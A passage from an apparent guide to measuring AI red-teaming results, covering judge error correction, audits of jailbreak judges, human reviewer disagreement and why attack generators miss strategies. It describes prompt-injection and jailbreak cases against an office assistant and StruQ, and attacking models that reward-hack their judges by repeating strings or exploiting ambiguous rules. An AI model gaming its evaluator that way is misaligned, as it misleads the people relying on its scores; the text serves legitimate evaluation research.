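The corrected rate is uncertain because the judge's error rates are estimated from a sample. Suppose the sample contains 200 attacks that really failed, and the judge flagged 16 of them as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is then 8%, but with a sample this small the 95% interval runs from roughly 4% to 12%. If the FPR is 4%, the true success rate is about 9%. If it is 12%, the true success rate is zero. So the company has good reason to think that the reported 12% is too high, but it doesn't yet know whether leaks are common or almost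 nonexistent.

Errors in TPR matter much less in this example. If TPR were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would rise only from 4.9% to 5.6%. When attacks rarely succeed, most of the correction depends on the labelled failures. A random sample contains plenty of these but few real successes, so it gives only a rough estimate of how many successes the judge misses.

The correction also needs a judge that distinguishes successes from failures reasonably well. The formula divides by TPR − FPR, so when the two rates are close, a small error in the reported ASR becomes a large error in the corrected one. If they are equal, the judge flags successes and failures equally often, and its ASR contains no information about the true rate. The formula can also give a negative answer when chance pushes the reported ASR below the FPR, which is best read as a sign that the true rate is too low for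 this judge to measure.

A single labelled sample isn't enough if the judge's error rates differ between targets or attack methods. If the company pooled equal numbers of labels from the two targets with expected ASRs of 60% and 46%, it would estimate a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%. Applying those rates to each target would give corrected success rates of about 62% and 38%. The true rate is 50% for both, so the correction would widen a false gap of 14 points to 23. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's performance separately by target and by attack method, which requires labels from each.

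### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to combine a few human labels with many automated verdicts is *prediction-powered inference*. It skips the two error rates and directly estimates how far the judge's average is from the human one:

estimate = judge's success rate on all attempts + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled sample,

where each verdict is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

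Suppose the office assistant faces 10,000 attempts and the judge flags 1,200 of them, or 12%. People label a random 500 and find 24 real leaks, where the judge had flagged 60. The judge has overcounted by 36 in 500, or 7.2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12% − 7.2% = 4.8%. If the sample is random, this method gives the right answer on average however bad the judge is, though a bad judge makes the estimate less precise.

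That loss of precision can be large enough that the human labels alone give a more precise estimate. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 8%, the estimate above has a 95% margin of about ±2.5 points. Using only the 500 human labels also gives 4.8%, but with a margin of about ±1.9 points. The margin is wider with the judge because its many false alarms add more noise than its verdicts remove.

A refined version of the method multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the margin. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. In this example the best weight is about 0.36, which reduces the margin to about ±1.6 points, still a modest gain from 10,000 automated verdicts. If the judge had an FPR of 1% and the same TPR, even the basic method would have a margin of about ±1.1 points. The company would need nearly 1,400 human labels, instead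 of 500, to match that without the judge.

Like the correction formula, prediction-powered inference can mislead when the labelled sample doesn't come from the attempts the company wants to measure. Labels from last month's target or from a benchmark show only how the judge performed there.

### What audits of judges have found

Concern about inflated success rates was well established by 2024, when Souly, Lu and colleagues published the evaluator StrongREJECT. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, credits them with showing that many jailbreaks with high reported success rates were "empty", meaning the model didn't refuse but its answer had little real content. StrongREJECT was meant to be a better judge, but later audits comparing it and other judges with human labels produced mixed results at best.

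Gao tested four judges on 596 replies from the validation set of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Three people labelled each reply, and Gao treated the majority verdict as correct. One judge was a classifier that HarmBench's developers trained for this task, and the other three were small general-purpose models given a short grading instruction. In the table, *precision* is the share of flagged replies that people also marked as harmful. The last column is derived from Gao's other figures.

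| Judge | Precision | TPR | Share of replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | about 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | about 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | about 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | about 3% |

People marked about 45% of the replies as harmful. Depending on the judge, the same replies would give a success rate from 3% to 53%. The classifier overcounts harmful replies, while the general-purpose models undercount them, in two cases by a very large margin.

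These results may not apply to language-model judges in general. Gao used small, compressed open models without tuning their instructions, and acknowledges that the wording may explain part of the low TPR. Larger models or clearer instructions might produce much better results. But a team that used one of these models without checking it could have reported a success rate of 3% and concluded that its target was nearly safe.

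Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. This removes the false successes and leaves the real ones that the judge correctly identified, which make up a share TPR × *a* of all attempts. The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which misses very few successes. Its ASR falls from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. The correction hardly helps Qwen2.5-7B, whose ASR stays at about 8%, because nearly all its errors are missed successes, a limit Gao also notes.

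Precision also changes with the true success rate, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 8% has a precision of 92% when half of all attacks succeed, but only 37% when 4.9% do. The HarmBench classifier's figures imply an FPR of about 16%. If it kept the same error rates in a campaign where 1% of attacks succeeded, about 94% of the attacks it flagged as successful would have failed. Precision measured on a balanced validation set is therefore a poor guide to precision against a well-defended target.

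Some papers check their judge on their own data, which is better than relying on a benchmark. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak that unfolds over long conversations, sampled 300 conversations from eight pairings of attacker and target, then discarded those with broken formatting, leaving 279. Two doctoral students in cybersecurity labelled each one and settled their disagreements by discussion. The three candidate judges scored 86%, 66% and 62% on F1, which combines precision and TPR. The choice of judge could affect the attacks as well as their scores, because the judge also gave the attacker feedback during the conversation.

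The researchers estimate that the judge has a false positive rate of about 12% and a true positive rate of about 85%, and say that this produces an error of about 2.5 percentage points in the attack success rate. But the error depends on the true success rate. With those rates, the measured success rate would be 19% when the true rate is 10%, and 78% when it is 90%. The error stays within 2.5 points only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%, where the false successes and the missed ones roughly cancel. A margin of error estimated on one target can therefore be badly misleading when applied to another.

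*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most pessimistic of these audits. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests. They used StrongREJECT to pick out the replies that looked harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of those. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers, who had to pass a short quiz before starting, for the rest. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the assignments, they agreed with the labellers 95% of the time about whether a reply was harmful.

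StrongREJECT flagged 6,642 replies as successes, but by the paper's counts people marked only 1,437 of them, about 22%, as harmful. The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but its observation that labels became less frequent as the harm score rose fits the counts. The labellers counted partial compliance as harmful and didn't require the information to be correct, so their criterion wasn't especially strict.

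Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful. Average accuracy was close to the 50% that guessing would achieve. The HarmBench classifier, which was 90% accurate in Gao's test, was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unmodified harmful requests and 58% of the time on Gemma-27B's. Adjusting the threshold at which a judge calls a reply harmful made little difference.

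Much of this difference probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues selected the replies. StrongREJECT had already removed the obvious refusals, which are easy for any judge to classify. The remaining replies were a mix of real successes and harmless replies that StrongREJECT had wrongly marked as successes. A judge with near-random accuracy on that set could still do better on a whole campaign, where most replies may be plain refusals. But a red team that adds a second judge to catch the first one's mistakes may get little help from it.

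The selection also limits how far the labels can correct the results. Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT had marked as safe, so the data give its precision but not its TPR or FPR. Schwinn and colleagues explain that labelling those replies would have used up their budget on refusals. They correct for precision, which reverses the ranking of the attacks in one comparison. *Best-of-N*, which makes up to 10,000 randomly altered attempts at each request, goes from the highest reported success rate to the lowest.

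Part of that reversal may come from the correction itself. Multiplying by precision makes sense if each request counted as successful has only one flagged reply. If best-of-N produces ten flagged replies for the same request, the attack worked if at least one of them is actually harmful. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, the chance of that is about 92%. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. But the errors may well not be independent. If all ten replies contain the same harmless phrase that triggers a false flag, the other nine flags add no evidence that the attack worked.

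### When the generator learns from the judge

Inside the attack loop, even a small false positive rate (FPR) can produce many false successes simply through repetition. Suppose the office assistant never leaks anything and the judge has an FPR of 2%. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A red team that sends 100 emails for each of 20 private files would expect the judge to report about 17 files as stolen. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% for each file, the judge would need an FPR of about 0.05%, or one false alarm in 2,000 failures. The lowest FPR in Gao's audit was about 0.6%, from the judge that missed 94% of the real successes.

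Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent. The judge might misread every reply about one file because its name contains a suspicious word, and never misread the replies about another. If errors cluster like this, fewer files will appear stolen than the calculation predicts. But the errors will also be repeatable, which makes them worse than random ones if the generator is learning from the results, because it is rewarded every time it triggers them.

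Imagine that 1% of the generator's first emails lead to a harmless reply that the judge always wrongly labels as a leak. The generator keeps its highest-scoring emails and writes more like them, and after several rounds half of its emails lead to such replies. The judge's false positive rate has risen from about 1% to about 50%, even though the judge hasn't changed. A correction based on labels from the first round would now be badly wrong. The team needs fresh labels from later rounds, including labels for the final attacks it plans to report.

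The evidence that attacks end up fooling judges is stronger for repeated sampling than for optimisation. Schwinn and colleagues followed several attacks as they progressed, including one that trains on a judge's scores. Neither the human ratings of harm nor the judges' scores rose consistently. The judges' scores should have risen if the attacks had steadily learned to fool them, so the attacks may have been responding mostly to random variation.

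Nasr and colleagues describe a clearer case of reward hacking. They attacked StruQ, a defence that trains a model to keep the user's instructions separate from the data it processes. An attack succeeded if text hidden in the data made the target model output a chosen phrase. The attacking model scored higher when the target model gave that phrase a higher probability. But the attacking model could write both the phrase and the text around it, so it repeated a string many times, which made the target model more likely to continue the repetition. This raised the score, but it only exploited a well-known tendency of language models and revealed almost nothing about the defence.

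This exploit was possible because the score recorded more than success or failure. Attackers need that detail to improve. Nasr and colleagues found that a yes-or-no score would reduce their search-based attacks to random guessing, so they had a separate model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. But a finer score also rewards behaviour that merely resembles progress. Using the finer score during the search and a stricter test to count the final successes can limit this problem.

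Wallace and colleagues found that the attacking models they trained at OpenAI also exploited ambiguous rules. In one example, the target's instructions ban emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker requests a reply in Chinese. The program that checks the reply treats the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols and records a successful attack. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly used prompts like this.

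It's unclear whether the program was wrong. Whoever wrote the rule probably wanted to prevent decorative symbols and hadn't thought about other writing systems, but a literal reader could argue that Chinese characters are symbols. More human labels wouldn't settle this unless the labellers knew what the rule was for. The practical solution is to rewrite the rule or exclude the case. The attack was still useful because it showed that the rule was ambiguous.

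### Filters, panels and checking by hand

Wallace and colleagues tried to prevent reward hacking by requiring GPT-Red's attacks to pass validity checks before earning any reward. Programs and language models carry out these checks. A program might check that a fake search result matches the search tool's real format, or that it isn't too long. When GPT-Red replaces an image, the new one must keep the information that the target needs for the user's original task. Otherwise, GPT-Red could make the target fail by removing that information instead of taking control of the target.

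The jailbreak exercises needed additional filters because their scoring is less clear-cut. A rubric scores how close the target's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, and GPT-Red's reward rises with that score. GPT-Red could easily cheat by putting the harmful material in the prompt and asking for a translation. The reply would score highly, but the user would have learned nothing new. One filter therefore rejects prompts that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change. Another rejects prompts that don't look like a plausible conversation with a user.

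These filters address known tricks, but they can also make mistakes. A filter that is too strict will reject real attacks that look odd, and the generator will learn to avoid that style even if a human attacker would use it. If the filter is too lenient, the generator can learn to get past it, just as it learns to satisfy the judge. Wallace and colleagues examined their validity checks qualitatively and consider them highly effective, but an error rate measured on human-labelled attacks would be stronger evidence.

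Another defence is to require several judges to agree. If three judges each have an FPR of 2% and their errors are independent, all three will mark a failed attack as a success only 0.0008% of the time. They will also miss more real successes. If each has a TPR of 90%, all three will agree on only 73% of them. This would still be worthwhile in a long campaign, where false successes accumulate with every attempt.

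In practice, judges often make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found some requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. They also measured each judge's accuracy on the replies that all the other judges had misjudged. For three of the judges, accuracy was between 17% and 30% on these replies, compared with between 51% and 59% overall. If the judges' errors had been independent, accuracy would not have dropped. If three judges in a panel each have a false positive rate of 2%, and all three share even half of their false positives, the panel's rate is at least 1%. At 1%, the chance of a false success in 100 tries is still about 63%.

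A second judge is more useful if it isn't used in training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* used the checklist judge to reward the generator, then tested it on new attack goals with detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The generator had never received rewards from these detectors, but it still produced more successful attacks than the untrained model. Tricks that work only on the training judge can't easily explain that improvement. The check is useful, but it doesn't replace human labels because it would miss tricks that fool both judges.

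The most direct remedy is to check the flagged successes by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did. This is practical when there aren't too many of them. When Wallace and colleagues reran a set of human-written prompt injections on GPT-5.6, the automatic grader recorded one success. Someone read the transcript and found that the grader was wrong, so the reported result is that GPT-5.6 resisted every attack.

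Hand-checking only the flagged transcripts doesn't find successes the judge missed, so it can only lower the success rate. In the payroll example with 1,000 attempts, reading all 120 flagged transcripts would reduce the count to 44 real leaks. The other five leaks would be among the 880 transcripts the judge marked as failures, and a reviewer sampling those at random would have to read about 180 to find one.

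Human attackers can help here because they know when they think they have succeeded. In the red-teaming competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, a program scored each attack, and contestants could appeal to human judges if they thought it was wrong. The $20,000 in prizes gave contestants a good reason to appeal when the program missed a success, but they had little reason to report a success it had wrongly credited to them. Nobody appeals when a judge misses a success by an automated generator, so a team that uses one has to read some of the supposed failures to find these errors.

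## How far can human verdicts be trusted?

Human labels can correct an automated judge only if they are right. People who read the same reply often disagree about whether an attack succeeded, and how a red team should handle the disagreement depends on its cause.

### Three causes of disagreement

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate vague rules, mistakes and differences in values. All three could come up with the office assistant:

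- **A vague rule.** The assistant tells an outsider the average salary in each department. The rule forbids sending out "payroll data" but doesn't mention averages, so one reviewer marks a leak and the other doesn't. The company should rewrite the rule.
- **A mistake.** The assistant puts one person's salary near the end of a long reply, and a reviewer stops reading too early. A second reviewer would probably catch it.
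- **A difference in values.** The assistant makes a joke about a colleague's accent. Both reviewers understand the rule against offensive content and have read the joke carefully, but only one finds it offensive. More reviewers won't settle this, so the red team should report how the verdicts split.

The usual practice is to take a majority vote, which treats all three cases as noise. Suppose five people review 100 replies. All five call 10 of the replies harmful, three of the five call another 10 harmful, and one of the five calls another 20 harmful. A majority vote gives a success rate of 20%. Counting only unanimous verdicts gives 10%, and counting every reply that at least one reviewer called harmful gives 40%. Publishing all three figures would show readers that reviewers disagreed about half of the successes counted by majority vote.

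Oesterling and colleagues admit that vagueness and values are hard to separate. For example, deciding whether departmental averages count as payroll data means deciding how much privacy employees are owed. A clearer rule will lead reviewers to give the same verdict, but only because someone has made that choice for them.

It's also hard to tell from a label why a reviewer chose it. Asking for reasons takes time, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues try to infer the rules each person followed from their labels. They used *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), in which 123 Americans each rated the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and people trying to provoke it. Oesterling's team used a language model to tag features of each conversation, such as the chatbot changing the subject. They then fitted a short set of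 rules to each rater's labels and compared it with rules fitted to expert labels.

Some raters marked conversations as unsafe because the user was offensive, even though the chatbot replied safely. Oesterling and colleagues class this as a mistake, because the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute those verdicts to a vague policy, but the fitted rules show only which features accompany a verdict. A rater who penalises changing the subject may have found the policy unclear, or may have understood it and thought it too lenient. The method narrows down what to ask the raters, but finding out their reasons still requires asking them.

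In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) collected reasons as well as ratings. Two people rated each of 8,360 adversarial dialogues with a chatbot on a four-point scale, from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and explained their ratings. If the ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the dialogue and both explanations, then rated it too. The researchers kept all three ratings. Even if the explanations don't reveal what drove the first two ratings, they give the third person arguments to weigh.

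The explanations also exposed gaps in the instructions. Raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rules. Some excused the model when it behaved well at first and produced harmful content later, reasoning that the attacker had tricked it. Since tricking the model is the purpose of red-teaming, reviewers' instructions should rule out that excuse.

### Measuring agreement

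The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two reviewers give the same verdict. This can be misleading when most attacks fail, because two reviewers who mark nearly everything as a failure will agree most of the time without reading anything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer had handed out the same number of each verdict at random. As with Fleiss's kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

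Suppose two reviewers, Ana and Ben, each read 100 transcripts from the office assistant:

| | Ben: leak | Ben: no leak |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: leak | 6 | 4 |
| Ana: no leak | 4 | 86 |

The two reviewers agree on 92 of the 100 transcripts, so *p*ₒ is 0.92. Each marks 10% as leaks, so by chance they would both say "leak" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "no leak" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). That makes *p*ₑ 0.82, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. The 92% is much less impressive given that the reviewers agreed on only six of the 14 transcripts that at least one of them called a leak.

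Kappa also depends on how common successes are. If Ana and Ben had each marked half the transcripts as leaks and still agreed on 92, kappa would be 0.84. Comparing kappas from two exercises can therefore mislead if attacks succeed much more often in one of them.

Krippendorff's alpha is a related statistic that can handle many raters, missing ratings and ordered scales. Weidinger and colleagues report an alpha of 0.50 on their four-point scale and 0.47 when they reduce it to yes or no. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement of only 0.24 among people judging how harmful AI-generated images were. But the study deliberately favoured images that had divided earlier reviewers, so that figure isn't typical of image review.

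Reviewers can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose Ana and Ben both make the mistake that Oesterling and colleagues found, and judge the user's request instead of the assistant's reply. Half the requests are blatantly malicious and half look harmless, so Ana and Ben mark the first half as successes and the second half as failures. This gives a kappa of 1 and a success rate of 50%, but if the assistant refused every request, the correct rate is 0%. A few transcripts with known answers would catch this error, but a third reviewer trained in the same way would not.

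### Risks that people disagree about

How much reviewers can be expected to agree depends on the risk. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues call a risk *dissentive* if people may disagree about its definition or severity, as with hate speech. They call a risk *consentive* if people agree on both, so a reviewer can recognise the harm without context. Their examples include revealing private information and writing phishing messages. Of the 104 research papers they classified, 69 studied dissentive risks, 19 consentive risks, 14 both and 2 neither.

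Feffer and colleagues think this balance is wrong, because preventing output that may be acceptable in some contexts takes attention away from output that never is. That conclusion seems hasty, because a contested harm can still be serious and some supposedly uncontested harms depend on context. For example, companies send their own staff fake phishing messages as training. The survey itself describes the two types as ends of a spectrum.

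The distinction still helps to interpret a low kappa. Nearly everyone agrees that an outsider shouldn't get the payroll file. If reviewers often disagree about whether an outsider got it, the rule is probably vague or someone is being careless, and the company should fix that before publishing a success rate. With offensive jokes, kappa may stay low however carefully reviewers work.

### Does it matter who the reviewers are?

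Aroyo and colleagues recruited raters in roughly balanced groups by age, gender and ethnicity, and removed 19 of the 123 for poor-quality work. They also had labels from the company's trust-and-safety experts, with five experts checking each label. The experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts saw a problem in 30% of all conversations, and only the majority of raters did in 4%. Using the raters' majority verdicts instead of the experts' would therefore have lowered the measured failure rate by about 26 percentage points.

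These experts write the guidelines that raters follow, so the gap may show how well they know company policy more than how well they recognise harm. Rastogi and colleagues found a difference in the opposite direction. They had 637 people from 30 demographic groups judge 1,000 pairs of prompts and images, and compared their verdicts with earlier ones from raters trained in safety policy. The trained raters missed many images the diverse group considered harmful, especially images involving bias.

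Part of this result comes from how the researchers chose the images. Someone had submitted each one as unsafe, and the researchers favoured images that split the trained raters, including many that most of them had called safe. That would make the trained raters look lenient compared with almost anyone. The researchers also asked the diverse raters how harmful each image was to themselves and to others, and used the higher score. Neither study shows that experts are generally stricter or more lenient than the public.

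Differences between demographic groups were fairly small. According to Rastogi and colleagues, a woman gave a higher score than a man for harm to herself with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The largest difference between ethnic groups was between Black and white raters, with a probability of 0.57. Small differences can still change verdicts when only a few people review each case. In simulations using 450 bias images chosen to be contentious, all-South Asian, all-Latino and all-Black panels of five each flagged 24 to 28 images (about one in twenty) that panels drawn from everyone else would probably have passed.

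Weidinger and colleagues tested whether people judge attacks on their own group differently from outsiders. For hate speech, members of the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 50% of ratings, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model didn't challenge a user's offensive remark.

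A group's higher rate of objections doesn't prove that its members are more accurate. Weidinger and colleagues argue that group members know the relevant stereotypes better, and that the people a remark targets should have priority in judging whether it's offensive. The second argument doesn't depend on accuracy. A red team that accepts it should recruit reviewers from the targeted groups and report their verdicts separately, because a general majority vote could hide them. When reviewers judge whether a payroll file was stolen, their background probably matters much less than whether they read to the end.

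### When the verdict needs a specialist

Some verdicts depend on facts that a layperson can't check. When a jailbreak makes a model's science less accurate, as it did with Claude Opus 4, the wrong answers could look as dangerous as the right ones to a reviewer with no scientific training. The same problem arises when a reviewer has to decide whether attack code would work, a dose is harmful or a disclosure breaks a particular country's law.

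Verdicts can also be less reliable when a reviewer can't read the language and has to rely on a translation, which may lose an insult, a local reference or an instruction. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft exercise that began with prompt injections in a language with little training data and ended with the theft of private user data.

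There is little direct evidence on how much specialists improve verdicts. The experts in *DICES Dataset* were specialists in content policy, not biology or hacking. Weidinger and colleagues gave medical dialogues to medical professionals and dialogues about public affairs to fact-checkers, but the comparison they report is between members of targeted groups and outsiders. Oesterling and colleagues mention a conversation in which a chatbot seemed to recommend tea for a cough. Raters with a college education marked it unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less marked it safe. The difference might reflect medical knowledge, but it could equally reflect attitudes to home remedies.

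Whether a verdict needs a specialist therefore depends mostly on what is being judged. A layperson can recognise a refusal and can usually tell whether the assistant attached a file. If success depends on whether the reply is correct or would work, the reviewer has to know the subject. Laypeople can screen out the plain refusals and leave the rest to specialists, as long as they also pass on any case they don't understand. Rastogi and colleagues included an "unsure" option for this reason.

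Specialists can also make mistakes, such as dismissing a paragraph as common knowledge when the threat model describes a novice. The instructions should remind them to judge what the attacker described in the threat model would gain.

### Tired and distressed reviewers

Reviewing is slow and repetitive. The median rating in *DICES Dataset* took two minutes, so someone working at that pace would need nearly 12 hours to rate all 350 conversations. Every rater saw the same conversations, so differences between raters can't come from what they were shown. Rastogi and colleagues gave each person only about 50 images, which took 37 minutes on average, but they needed far more people.

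Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Those checks can catch carelessness, but not a conscientious person who has read 200 refusals and misses a leak in the next transcript. To detect that, a red team could include some transcripts with known answers and check whether accuracy on them falls during a session. Weidinger and colleagues also paid for time spent so that nobody gained by rushing, whereas Ganguli and colleagues had paid by the task.

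The material can harm red-teamers. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that they face a risk that content moderators don't, because they have to play the attacker. To find out whether a model will write racist propaganda, for instance, a red-teamer may spend hours writing as a white supremacist. The paper cites interviews by Zhang and colleagues in which red-teamers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and *moral injury*, meaning guilt or shame over acts that violate one's moral beliefs.

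The interviews show that some red-teamers suffer psychologically from the work, but not how many. When Anthropic surveyed its red-teamers about their wellbeing, they felt positive about the work. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since a task can be absorbing on the day and still cause trouble later. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is little empirical research on the psychological effects.

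Pendse and colleagues therefore argue largely by analogy. They point to higher rates of post-traumatic symptoms among veterans who had killed, and to distress among slaughterhouse workers. A closer comparison is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real, and weaker signs when she communicated only by text. This makes it plausible that abusing a chatbot is stressful, but a stress response during an experiment does not establish lasting injury.

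Automated attack generators could spare people the role-playing, but they could also leave reviewers with far larger amounts of disturbing material to read, which would make the job more like content moderation. Many content moderators are contractors without health benefits, and confidentiality agreements often prevent them from talking about what they have seen. Red-teamers can face similar restrictions.

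*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* lists content warnings, breaks, mood monitoring, the right to opt out and a choice of topics as possible safeguards. OpenAI's guidance on outside red-teamers adds mental-health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Rastogi and colleagues first showed raters only the prompt, then let them choose whether to view the image or skip it. These measures are cheap and sensible, but there is little evidence about how well they protect red-teamers.

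Opting out can also affect the results. If the people who find racist abuse most distressing skip it, those who remain may judge it more leniently. Reviewers should still be allowed to skip cases, but the red team should record who skips what and, where possible, pass each skipped case to someone with a similar background.

### Letting a model help the reviewer

Microsoft's red team found fully manual testing impractical as the number of AI products grew. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026), a workshop outline, describes a tension between testing at scale and protecting people's expertise and wellbeing. A model could ease this tension by summarising or translating a long transcript, blurring a disturbing image or suggesting a verdict for a person to confirm.

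Suggested verdicts are risky because of *anchoring*, people's tendency to stay close to an answer they have already seen. In the earlier sample of 500 attempts on the office assistant, 24 were real leaks and the judge flagged 60 attempts. Suppose that 38 of the flags are false alarms and that the judge misses two leaks. Reviewers who make no mistakes and don't see the judge's verdicts will find all 24 leaks and report a success rate of 4.8%.

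Now suppose the reviewers see the judge's verdict first and accept half of its errors. They confirm 19 of the false alarms and overlook one of the leaks the judge missed, so they report 42 leaks, or 8.4%. Their agreement with the judge rises from 92% to 96%, and kappa from about 0.49 to 0.78. The company would conclude that its judge had become more reliable, but agreement rose because the human labels got worse.

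The suggestion also depends on which model makes it. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label the same set of replies, each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. A model also can't easily replace a varied panel of people. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small model to rate images as a member of each demographic group would. Its ratings had an average correlation of only 0.23 with the group's real ratings, compared with 0.02 when it wasn't given the demographic details. Larger models may do better.

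A company can keep most of the benefit by having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the model's. If the two differ, the reviewer can reread the transcript and change their verdict, and the company keeps both versions. Rereading catches slips such as an overlooked salary, and the first verdicts remain independent enough to test the judge. This method saves less time than confirming the model's suggestions, because the reviewer still has to read every transcript.

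Assistance from a model is safer when the reviewer can check it directly. If the model points to the line where the assistant pasted a salary, the reviewer can compare it with the payroll file. The reviewer has no equivalent check when a model suggests that a joke is offensive, and a reviewer who defers to the suggestion is no longer giving an independent opinion. Even highlighting can mislead, since a reviewer who reads only the highlighted lines will miss whatever the model missed. To measure how much its reviewers defer, a company can hide the suggestions on a random share of cases and compare the verdicts with those on the rest.

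## Why do attack generators miss some strategies?

Reviewers can judge only the attacks they see. If the generator never produces a strategy that would work, even a perfect judge may report that the target resisted every attack.

Saying that the generator "cannot conceive" of the missing attack could mean three different things. Suppose the generator attacking the office assistant can only write emails.

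An attack is *unavailable* if it requires an action the generator cannot take. A calendar invitation might get the payroll file out, but this generator cannot send one, so the probability that it produces this attack is exactly zero.

An attack is *improbable* if the generator could produce it but almost never does. For example, the assistant might obey instructions in a Welsh email, but the generator writes only one email in a million in Welsh.

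An attack is *discarded* if the generator produces it but the judge wrongly rejects it. For example, a judge that checks only attachments would reject an attack that shares a link to the payroll folder.

More computation can find improbable attacks, but finding unavailable ones requires a change to the rules. For attacks that the judge wrongly discarded, more computation helps only if the judge's errors are random, because it might then accept a later copy. A judge that never checks links, for example, will reject every copy of an attack that depends on one.

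A judge can miss more real successes even when it has improved overall. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) describe a coding agent that rewrites attack programs. They changed their judges' rubric to count only replies that help someone do harm as successes. Across three human-labelled datasets, average precision rose from 66.5% to 91.3%, but the true positive rate fell from 90.6% to 86.0%. The new rubric was probably worth adopting, but judges using it miss about 14% of real successes, up from about 9%.

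### How many attempts does a rare strategy take?

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also gives the chance that a strategy of probability *p* appears at least once in *n* independent attacks. Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. A strategy that appears once in 100 attacks takes about 300 attacks to find, and one that appears once in a million takes about three million. The half a million questions that Perez and colleagues generated from a one-line prompt would have had only a 39% chance of including a one-in-a-million strategy. If *p* is zero, no number of attacks is enough.

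Finding that a strategy works takes more attempts than generating it once. If one in ten Welsh emails succeeds and the judge recognises half of the successes, the number of attempts needed rises from three million to 60 million. Even three million attempts can be impractical against an agent. At two minutes each, they would take more than 11 years of total running time, though a company could run many at once.

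Feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a strategy combines three unusual ingredients, each of which appears independently in one email in 100, so that all three appear together in one email in a million. If each ingredient slightly improves an email's score, the loop can keep an email that has one and look for the next. About 1,200 attempts would then give a 95% chance of finding all three. If the ingredients have no effect until they are combined, the scores give no guidance and it again takes three million attempts.

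Wallace and colleagues used the same attacking model to compare independent attempts with attempts refined after seeing each result. For the same number of queries to the target, refining produced successful attacks on more test cases, especially when the model had many queries.

### How rewards cause mode collapse

Feedback can also make rare strategies rarer. Suppose a generator divides its emails equally among three strategies that succeed 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. Using only the best strategy would raise the average to 90%, so reinforcement learning pushes the generator toward it, even though the company would then learn about one weakness instead of three. If training reduces a strategy's probability from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, finding it takes 300,000 attacks instead of 300.

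Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this by changing the reward. A language model first produces a wide range of attack goals, each with its own test of success and an example attack. The generator then makes several attempts at each goal, and its reward is a product:

reward = success × similarity to the example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity.

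The example term applies only to the first attempt and the difference term only to later ones. Because the terms are multiplied together, the generator can't make up for repeating itself by succeeding more often. The brevity term keeps the generator from making an attack look different by adding arbitrary text.

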